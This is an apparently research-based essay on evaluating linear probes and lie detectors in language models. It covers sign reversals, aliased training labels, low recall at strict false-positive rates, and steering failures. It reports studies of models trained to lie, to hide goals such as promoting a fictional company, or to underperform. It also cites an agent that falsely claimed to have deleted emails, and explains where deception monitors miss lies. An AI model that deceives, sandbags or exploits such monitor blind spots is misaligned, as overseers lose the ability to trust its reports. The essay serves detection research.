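Let h be the list of activations at one layer and one token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

s = w · h + b

The probability of the positive class is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With h = (2, 1), w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, s is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Probes are usually trained by logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The list w is an activation direction. Reversing the signs of w and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, and so reverses every verdict.

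A probe can be trained on labels that don't match its name. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) study a common kind of deception probe. Gemma 2 9B reads each factual statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. Only further tests can show whether the probe also detects lies the model wasn't told to tell.

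### A truth probe without a sign

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe for truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the answer words alone don't separate the two. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities of truth for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, make this quantity small:

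[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the useless solution in which both are 0.5.

For "Are cats mammals?", a good probe might give p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, for a total CCS loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. A reversed probe gives 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss is also 0.01. CCS can therefore find the activation direction but can't determine its sign.

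Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. They computed accuracy under both readings of each test set and kept the higher figure, which is the folding rule max(a, 1 − a). CCS averaged 71.2% over five models. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%.

Folding suits their question, which was whether unlabelled activations contain the answers. It also raises chance accuracy only slightly, to an average of about 52% for random guesses on 400 balanced questions. But folding picks a sign separately for each test set. A probe that was right on 80% of film reviews and 20% of general-knowledge questions would score 80% on both, and a user would have no way to know that its readings on the general-knowledge questions need reversing.

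Burns and colleagues describe a way to recover the sign in principle. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" is false and "at least one is true" is true. The group that contains "at least one is true" is the true one. This works only if the model can evaluate compound statements.

A simpler way to choose the probe's sign is to use a few questions with known answers. If a probe separates true from false with 71% accuracy, an evaluator using 25 labelled questions will pick the right sign about 99% of the time. The evaluator should then keep that sign fixed for every test set and report any result below 50% without flipping it.

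A probe with the right sign may still detect the wrong property. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 paper, notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

### Negated statements

A sign chosen on one kind of sentence can also be wrong on another. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes misclassified the negations of statements they were trained on. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's 2024 explanation (summarised by Jayabahu, 2026, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*) is that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes two activation directions, one for truth in general and one whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains a negation.

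In this invented example, the general part contributes 1 to the score and the reversing part contributes 2.

| Statement | Truth | General part | Reversing part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain | False | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain | True | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The AUROC is 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones. On all four together it is 0.75, because the probe ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly. A reader who saw only the 0.75 would think the probe was mediocre on all the statements, when it systematically ranks the negated ones in reverse.

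Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two parts. Both parts fit the labels perfectly on affirmative statements alone, so training on those gives no basis for choosing between them.

### When truth and the prescribed answer share a label

Jayabahu created the same ambiguity with honest and deceptive answers. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

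| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest and the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe for the bit and a probe for the prescribed answer would have identical training data, so they are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The training data don't determine how the probe will behave with rivals, where the two labels are always opposite.

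It does fix the relation between two scores. On rival conversations, the AUROC for the secret bit is the share of pairs in which a conversation with a bit of 1 scores higher than one with a bit of 0. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is the share of the same pairs in which the other conversation scores higher. With ties counted as half in both cases,

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(secret bit)

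A truth AUROC of 0.006 is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, regardless of the model's internals.

For the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. Each prompt assigned two random letters to the values 0 and 1, and the model answered with one of them, so a probe couldn't work by reading which letter was about to appear. Jayabahu trained one probe on conversations with allies only and another on conversations with both allies and rivals. The table gives their AUROCs for the secret bit on new rival conversations, measured at the model's last layer.

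| Model | Lies to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
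| Mistral-7B, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A linear probe could still find the bit, scoring 1.000 in the next column, so the truth had not disappeared from the model. But a researcher could easily read 0.006 as proof that it had, or that the model had learned to hide it.

A reversed probe would be dangerous in a monitor that raises an alarm when the probe's reading differs from the model's answer. If the secret bit is 1 and the model tells a rival it is 0, the reversed probe also gives 0, so the monitor would raise no alarm in exactly the conversations where the model lies.

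The last two rows are exceptions. These models gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. Splitting their lying rates by the secret bit would show nearly constant lying for one value and almost none for the other, whereas the overall rates make the deception look random. Jayabahu recommends reporting the split rates. The probes trained on allies alone did not reverse for these models, so aliased labels make a reversal possible but not certain.

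In every reversed model whose layers Jayabahu plotted, the probe trained on allies had a perfect AUROC at some earlier layer, so reporting only the best layer could hide the reversal at the last one.

The experiment's main results come from one game with single-token answers. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may simply read a retained copy of it. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, one model's probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models in that variant deceived reliably. The probe trained on both groups had about 700 examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes with equal amounts of data, so the gain may come partly from the extra data and not only from separating the labels. A probe can also read the bit even if the model doesn't use it, and *Asymmetries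 in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, a 2026 paper, reports that detecting deception and controlling it don't always go together.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare a probe's scores across prompts, or before and after training the model further. They can train a new probe for each condition (refitting) or train one probe and apply it unchanged (freezing). If a refitted probe's score changes, the cause could be the model's activations or the new probe.

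Jayabahu tested this with 14 versions of the system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights fixed. Probes refitted on each version's ally conversations had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals. A probe fitted under a reference prompt and then frozen had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000.

On the prompt with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986. Both probes had 100% accuracy on held-out ally conversations, so the usual check on honest data could not have distinguished them. They were also applied to the same activations from the same rival conversations, so the difference must come from the probes.

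Folding would change the 0.080 to 0.920 and shrink the gap from 0.906 to 0.066. A reader would conclude that both probes worked well, although one ranks the rival conversations in almost exactly the wrong order.

A frozen probe tests whether an old reading still works, while a refitted probe tests whether the information is still available, so an evaluator needs both scores. When Jayabahu took a probe fitted on the game with a stated bit and applied it unchanged to the game with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new game reached 1.000.

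The same comparison can also remove a doubt about a detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from 2026, used a probe that kept reading the original model's activations after the model was trained further. Retraining the probe on the new model's activations gave the same rates of undetected deception, within error. *Not One Belief*, also from 2026, trains a probe on the model's first answer and keeps it frozen while tracking its reading after the user replies, so retraining can't cause any change in the reading.

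### Lie detectors that track obedience

Existing lie detectors have a similar ambiguity. Language models are trained to be honest and to follow instructions, and in many datasets the true answer also follows the instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a test where honesty and instruction-following conflict. The model receives a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

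They also tested role-play, in which models answered questions as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and as an ordinary assistant. In the original data, a probe could identify the false answers from the system prompt alone, because only the characters give false answers. To prevent this, Von Klinski and colleagues placed both the character's and the assistant's answers after the same character prompt.

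These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive cases. The last column shows the effect of folding.

| Probe's training data | Role-play, original prompts | Role-play, shared prompt | Truth against obedience | Same, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.895 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 | 0.859 |
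| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 | 0.968 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Statements plus questions with a forced false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first row, including negated statements in the training data did not prevent a reversal on the obedience test, because separating truth from one rival label does not separate it from the others. The third row has the most severe reversal in the table, yet it would rank second after folding.

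The fourth row shows the danger of choosing a probe's sign from results on one dataset. Its developers gave this probe the opposite sign to the one its question suggests, because that worked better in their experiments. The probe did very well on the obedience test but badly on the original role-play data. On a further test, where a character privately holds a false belief, its AUROC was 0.000. Reversing the sign would raise that score to 1.000 but lower the obedience score from 0.956 to 0.044.

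To keep the probe in the last row from confusing truth with obedience, von Klinski and colleagues trained it partly on questions where the system prompt demands the false answer. It was the only probe in their study to stay above 0.9 in both role-play tests on all three models. Its perfect score on the obedience test is less surprising, given that training. Other confusions may remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests of rival labels but scored only 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt.

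These results also depend on how the evaluator defines a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement made in character as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it, because a user sees the same false content either way. Someone looking for a model that deceives its developers might not want the probe to flag a model that a user has asked to play a flat-earther. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, from June 2026, offers some support for treating the two cases differently. Prompting a model to play historical characters left its internal representation of truth largely unchanged, whereas more thorough character training began to shift it, most clearly in the larger model. An evaluator should decide which cases count as lies before computing a score, because that choice can determine whether a reading is a correct detection or a false alarm.

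### High AUROC, few catches

Even a probe that has the right sign and tracks the right property can miss most deception at a usable threshold. AUROC averages a detector's recall, here the share of deceptive cases it catches, over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. A monitor normally operates at one low false positive rate, because people have to investigate its alarms. A detector that caught no deception at false positive rates below 2%, and all of it from 2% up, would have an AUROC of 0.98.

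Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, and added pressures such as tool failures or conflicting orders. In one case, an agent ran out of search quota, deleted no emails and then reported deleting all the ones the user wanted gone. A language model compared each report with the record of the agent's actions and labelled false claims as falsification.

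The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs by Gemini agents. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught all 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 1% it caught 7 (18.9%). A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at a 2% false positive rate.

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 honest cases and 100 deceptive ones, and that these rates apply to each case.

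| False positive rate | False alarms | Deceptive cases caught | Deceptive cases missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 19 | 81 | 16% |
| 2% | 200 | 57 | 43 | 22% |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 0 | 17% |

At the 1% setting, about five of every six alarms are false and the probe misses most of the deception. A reader would not suspect either problem from an AUROC of 0.979. The best threshold depends on how burdensome an investigation is compared with how harmful a missed lie is, so a report should give the recall at several low false positive rates.

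The real trade-off could be worse than in the table. Zhang and colleagues measured false positives per turn but recall per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. If each honest turn had an independent 1% chance of an alarm, about 15% of honest 16-turn runs would contain at least one. The monitor would then raise about 1,500 false alarms for its 19 catches. Alarms within a run probably cluster, which would lower this number. Even so, an evaluator should count false alarms and catches in the same unit.

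The figures are also uncertain because there were few deceptive runs. With 7 catches out of 37, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 9% to 34%. The 100% recall at the 5% setting is compatible with a true rate of around 91%.

### One probe and many kinds of deception

A single recall figure can combine near-perfect detection of one kind of deception with almost no detection of another. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain false statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. The probes did well on several hard tests. In SHADE-Arena, where some agents secretly pursue a second task, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text-based monitor that saw only the agent's actions.

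Another of their tests used a model they had trained to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer. The model also learned to deny having this goal. With business customers, the probe detected the denials with an AUROC of 99.7% and caught 94% of them at a 2% false positive rate. With free customers, the AUROC was 75% and the probe caught only 2% of the denials, the same as guessing would at that false positive rate.

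Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this to how they trained the model. With free customers, they kept its behaviour close to that of the original model, which had no hidden goal. The model may therefore take on a different persona with these customers, whose denials are sincere. If so, it was correct that the probe did not flag the denials, because it detects statements that the model represents as false.

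Their results for another model, which other researchers had trained to underperform on mathematics, partly support this explanation. The probe detected that model's denials with an AUROC of only 63%, but the AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Even if the explanation is right, an auditor who questioned the Bird Labs model only as a free customer would learn nothing about how it treats businesses. If the model made equal numbers of denials to both groups, the overall recall would be 48%, which is not representative of either group.

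Natarajan and colleagues found similar differences between kinds of deception. Across ten datasets, the standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with an average of 0.689. Using the single best alternative, chosen on separate data, raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because they picked each probe after seeing its results on that dataset. When they split a dataset in half, the same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so part of the gain from choosing a probe for each dataset is real.

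In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe on made-up claims and tested it at about two-thirds of the model's depth. They found that its readings reversed between kinds of lie.

| Test | AUROC | Folded | Lies caught at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction to convince a user of something false | 0.84 | 0.84 | 99% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.56 | 10% |
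| Wrong answers to dangerous questions | 0.31 | 0.69 | 76% |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous task | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0% |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.74 | 46% |

The probe's average AUROC of 0.46 is close to chance because a good result and an almost complete reversal nearly cancel out. Folding makes the same probe look fairly good and gives the highest score to the test where the probe caught no lies.

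A new probe trained on half of the last dataset had an AUROC of 0.95 on the other half, so the activations did distinguish lies from honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to a simple made-up claim. Aliased labels could also explain the reversal. The made-up claims in the training data may have differed from honest ones in another property, such as obedience. If that difference ran the other way in the denials, the probe would reverse even if the model represented lying the same way in both cases. Only training data that separates lying from the other property can show which explanation is right.

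A detector's score also depends on how researchers obtain the lies in the test set. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that a detector separated honest answers almost perfectly from lies the model told on instruction, but hardly at all from lies it told spontaneously. A detector that catches every instructed lie and 2% of spontaneous ones would have a recall of about 90% on a test set with nine instructed lies for each spontaneous one. In ordinary use, where few people tell a model to lie to them, its recall would be close to 2%. Instructed lies are much easier to collect, so test sets may well contain too many of them.

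### Whose deception the probe detects

A deception probe makes a role error when it responds to deception that isn't the model's own. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a company spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified the same answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to departures from what the role calls for, which in this case was a lie.

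That is plausible because the training labels record the instruction, not whether the answer is true. A control by Jayabahu also suggests this. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions could still distinguish the two when the model's reply stated no value and so could not be a lie. An evaluator can check for this error by testing the probe on honest replies to deceptive instructions, summaries of novels about fraud, and news reports about scams, none of which should be flagged by a probe for the model's own deception.

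*AgentDecept* has a related limitation. A Gemini agent wrote the false report, but the probe reads the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processes the transcript. The probe can still help find suspicious reports, but its score is evidence about how GLM processes deceptive text, not about what happened inside the Gemini agent.

An evaluator can test whether a probe responds to more than the text by using identical text that is a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one had been trained to have. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. Across all eight models with hidden goals, though, its median AUROC was 90.8%. A simple baseline did about as well, with a median of 91.3%, by comparing the probabilities of the model's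 two possible answers when asked whether it had been truthful.

A user's lies are another possible source of false alarms. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026) models a message's activations as the sum of a part for the content, a vector u that is present only if the model wrote the message, and a remainder. Leaving aside the remainder, a probe with weights w gives nearly the same reading whether the model or the user wrote the text, unless w · u is clearly different from zero.

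Standard training does little to prevent this. If every training example is a message from the model, u is present in all of them, so it doesn't help separate honest messages from deceptive ones. The labels "this message contains a lie" and "the model lied" are also the same on every example. Adding lies by users as negative examples makes the two labels differ.

A test needs only four versions of each message, in which either the user or the model makes either a true or a false claim. For example, a customer in one conversation and the model in another might both claim that a parcel never arrived when the delivery record shows that it did. The probe should flag only the model's false claim. If it flags both, and users lie in 500 of 10,000 conversations, it could raise up to 500 false alarms, five times as many as the 1% setting allows. Raising the threshold to remove them would also make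 the probe miss some of the model's own lies.

### Finding cases with reliable labels

All of these checks need examples known to be honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, and that the workarounds proposed so far are useful but not enough on their own. As Jayabahu points out, the remedy of training on both honest and deceptive conversations also needs such examples, and a developer who has never caught a model lying has no labelled lies from it to use.

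Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by restricting their training data to statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. Anyone can check these labels without knowing what the model believes, but the method leaves out misleading statements that are literally true. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong.

An error rate that small would still matter at a strict threshold. If 0.74% of 10,000 cases labelled honest were really deceptive, 74 cases would be mislabelled. A false positive rate of 1% allows 100 alarms, and with an excellent probe, 74 of those might be correct detections of the mislabelled cases. Counting them as false positives would raise the threshold and lower the measured recall. Before setting the threshold, an evaluator should therefore reread the highest-scoring cases labelled honest and correct any wrong labels, using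 a rule fixed in advance so that the corrections don't simply favour the probe.

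## Checking the predicted effect by intervention

A probe with reliable labels and the right sign can still be a poor guide to changing a model, because its score shows only that its reading correlates with a property in the test data. An engineer who pushes the activations along the probe's vector, or switches off a feature that accompanies unwanted answers, also assumes that the model's output depends on that vector or feature in the expected way. If that assumption is wrong, the change may do nothing or move the output in the opposite direction.

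Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives the right answer, "Turkish", a probability of 0.349. A statistical method picked and ranked 39 features whose activity was associated with the model's answers on such questions. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering its probability. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

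### Three tests of an effect

Steering adds a vector to the activations, and ablation replaces some of them. In both cases the evaluator reruns the model and measures the change in its output. Gradient prediction estimates that change without the rerun. The gradient g lists how much the output would rise for a small increase in each activation. If Δ lists the amounts that an intervention adds to the activations, the predicted change is

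Δ · g = Δ₁g₁ + Δ₂g₂ + …

For example, if ablation lowers one activation by 2 and the gradient g there is −0.3, the predicted effect is a rise of 0.6. One backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation that developers use in training, gives g for every activation. An evaluator can predict the effects of thousands of features with little compute and check a sample of them with real interventions.

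Sign agreement is the share of nonzero measured effects whose sign was predicted correctly. It penalizes errors of sign but not of size, so predictions of +0.01 and +10 count the same. It also needs a baseline that doesn't use the explanation. If ablation lowers the output for 90 of 100 features and raises it for the other 10, a rule that always predicts a fall has a sign agreement of 90%. Reporting agreement separately for rises and falls would reveal this, because the rule would score 100% on falls and 0% on rises.

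### Why activations don't determine the sign

In this invented example, a model's tendency to refuse, R, depends on two activations, x and y, which happen to be equal on every prompt the evaluator has.

| Prompt | x | y | R = 3y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The correlation between x and R is +1, and R rises by 2 for each unit of x. But raising x alone by 1 lowers R by 1, so an engineer who strengthened x to get more refusals would get fewer of them.

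More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help determine the effect of x on R. For any number k, the formula R = kx + (2 − k)y fits every row of the table, and under that formula raising x alone by 1 changes R by k. The observations are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations alone may not determine the effect of an intervention. They take the function that turns activations into output and add a term that is zero on every observed set of activations but not elsewhere. This leaves every correlation, ranking and probe coefficient computed from the observations unchanged, but lets the intervention's effect take any value. The proof applies when the average edit includes a change that no combination of the observed differences can reproduce, and no other knowledge rules out the added term.

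In their experiments, the steering edit nearly always included a change that never occurred in the data. They compared prompts in groups of at most 11, whose activations can differ in at most ten independent directions, while a single token's activation vector had between 768 and 4,096 entries. For every model, the median share of an edit that lay outside the observed differences was above 99.9%. Larger groups would reduce that share. Anyone with access to the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient, which measures how the output responds even to changes that never occurred in the data.

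### The three terms of the gap

A probe can still yield a prediction about an intervention. The prediction, ρ, is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the output from the probe's reading, multiplied by the amount the edit changes that reading. The average of Δ · g over the prompts is α. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between ρ and α has exactly three terms.

Let Δ̄ be the average edit and ḡ the average gradient. Let b be the slopes of a linear fit of the output to all the activations at once. Finally, let v be the shift in all the activations that, in the observed data, goes with the change the edit makes to the probe's reading. Then

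ρ = v · b

α = Δ̄ · ḡ + e

ρ − α = v · (b − ḡ) + (v − Δ̄) · ḡ − e

The term v · (b − ḡ), called the Stein residual, compares the slope of the fitted line with the model's local slope. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations. Curvature alone can give the two slopes opposite signs. Suppose the output is 2x − x³ and x is always −1 or 1 in the data. The outputs are −1 and 1, so the fitted slope is +1. The local slope is 2 − 3x², which is −1 at both points, so a small increase in x lowers the output.

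The omitted-variable term, (v − Δ̄) · ḡ, covers activations that usually change with the probe's reading but that the edit does not change. In the refusal example, v is (1, 1), the edit is (1, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 3). The term is therefore 3, which is the whole difference between the probe's prediction of +2 and the true effect of −1.

The last term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so e is zero. Ablation removes more where a feature is more active, and the model may also be more sensitive there, so e can be nonzero. Suppose a feature has activation 0 and gradient 0 on half the prompts, and activation 2 and gradient 1 on the other half. Ablating it gives an average edit of −1, and the average gradient is 0.5, so their product is −0.5. The average of Δ · g is −1, so e is −0.5.

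### Predicted and measured signs

Guo and colleagues tested gradient and probe predictions of a feature's effect by ablating one feature at a time and measuring the change in the log-probability of the right answer. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. Among nonzero effects, gradient predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with only 17% to 35% for probe predictions.

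Guessing would give about 50%, but the 17% score doesn't show that the probes' predictions are reversed, because this measure counts a prediction of zero as wrong. Flipping the predictions therefore wouldn't produce 83%. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, and many features are active only on earlier tokens, so the probes predicted that ablating those features would have no effect.

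A separate comparison of the probe's prediction with the average gradient distinguishes these blind spots from reversals. In this comparison, predictions of 0.001 standard deviations or less count as no effect. The table counts feature-task pairs.

| Model | Gradient predicts no effect | Only the probe predicts no effect | Opposite signs | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
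| Gemma-2-2B | 55 | 68 | 26 | 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 146 | 131 | 74 | 106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 17 |

When both methods predicted an effect, the signs matched in 54% of cases for GPT-2 and 85% for Llama. Much of the probes' poor sign agreement therefore comes from cases where they predict no effect. Most of these cases disappear when a probe can read every token, although Guo and colleagues found that such probes still overestimated the effects.

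Some sign reversals between the probe and the gradient are real, but the raw count exaggerates the evidence for them. For steering with a fixed vector, the two disagreed on sign in 22% to 36% of cases. Sampling noise in the probe's slope would have caused disagreement in 39% to 45% of cases even if the true values were equal. Cases where both values differed significantly from zero are better evidence. In these, the signs were opposite in 27 of 141 cases for features chosen by the statistical ranking, and in 22 of 80 for features chosen for their large probe coefficients.

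Gradient predictions also had the right sign in all 380 cases tested with small steering steps. The probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects. In 28 comparisons, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with 3 times for the statistical ranking and once for the probe coefficient. These comparisons used absolute sizes, so they show which method finds influential features but don't test signs. Each analysis took at most about two GPU-hours per model.

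### The best probe and the best steering vector

A probe can detect a concept well by subtracting noise, but this makes its weights a bad guide for steering. Suppose activation x is a signal plus noise, and activation y is the same noise alone. The probe x − y recovers the signal perfectly, and its weights are (1, −1). If the model's output is x + 2y, adding (1, −1) to the activations lowers the output by 1. The difference between the average activations with and without the signal is (1, 0), and adding it raises the output by 1.

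Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of vectors ranging from a probe adjusted for noise to the plain difference of averages. A stronger push can make any vector look more effective, so they compared the vectors at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. They used three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the results fitted their prediction that the best vector for steering is closer to the difference of averages than the best vector for probing is. The exact position of the best steering vector was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate vector steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering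 texts matched.

The sign of a steering effect can also change with the prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how much a small push raises the total probability of words that express a concept, and write the change as a product:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the logits. Responsiveness is how much room the concept's words have to gain probability in the current context. Alignment is the correlation between each word's logit change and whether the word is on the concept's list. Capacity and responsiveness are standard deviations and can't be negative, so alignment alone determines the sign of the effect. In the experiments, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the push suppress the concept.

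The direction that best promotes a concept varies a lot between contexts. For most models, the vectors that best promoted the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A vector with a positive average effect may therefore have a negative effect on some recognisable group of prompts, and the average would hide this.

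Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only the 128 activation directions with the highest capacity. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma). So most of the information a probe needs is in a part of the activations that affects the output. However, a vector that reverses the intended effect by suppressing the concept gets about the same steering score as one that does nothing, because the test starts from neutral text and the score combines fluency with how strongly the text expresses the concept.

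### Properties that are readable but hard to change

Researchers sometimes take a good detection score as a sign that steering will work. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for an activation direction for capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They ablated this direction at every layer in three models and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

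| Model | AUROC of the vector | Change in switches to a wrong answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Ablation had a clear effect only for the vector with the highest AUROC, where it reduced switches from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether the model uses what the probe detects. Three results are weak support for this, especially since each comes from a different model. The interval for the smallest model includes a drop of 4.8 points, so ablating its vector could have just as large an effect. The interval for Llama excludes an effect that large, but about 13% of Llama's replies in this test got stuck in repetition, with or without the ablation. Comparing several probes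 of different quality in a single model would be a cleaner test. Adding the vector would also check the sign, since this should increase capitulation if removing the vector reduces it.

On medical questions, detecting errors worked to some extent, but correcting them failed. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied wrong answers to questions that Llama-3.1-8B gets right in at least 60% of attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The abstract reports this figure as balanced accuracy, but the main text gives balanced accuracy as 62.3%. Always choosing the more common class would give 66.7% accuracy, and the probe found only 34% of the target errors, so the signal was real but weak.

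Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors on 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy, and one vector shared by all kinds of error lowered it by 12.1 percentage points. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering still changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but overall it introduced at least as many mistakes as it corrected. Reporting only a near-zero change in accuracy would hide this, so evaluators should count corrections and new mistakes separately.

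One likely reason for the failure is that the vector for these errors overlaps heavily with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Removing this vector lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random vectors had almost no effect. Liu notes that the model may need the vector to reason correctly, which would explain the drop equally well. A small trained network that adjusted the activations differently for each input raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 mistakes and introducing 104 new ones. The failure therefore applies to fixed vectors and not to every intervention.

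### Matching the prediction to the intervention

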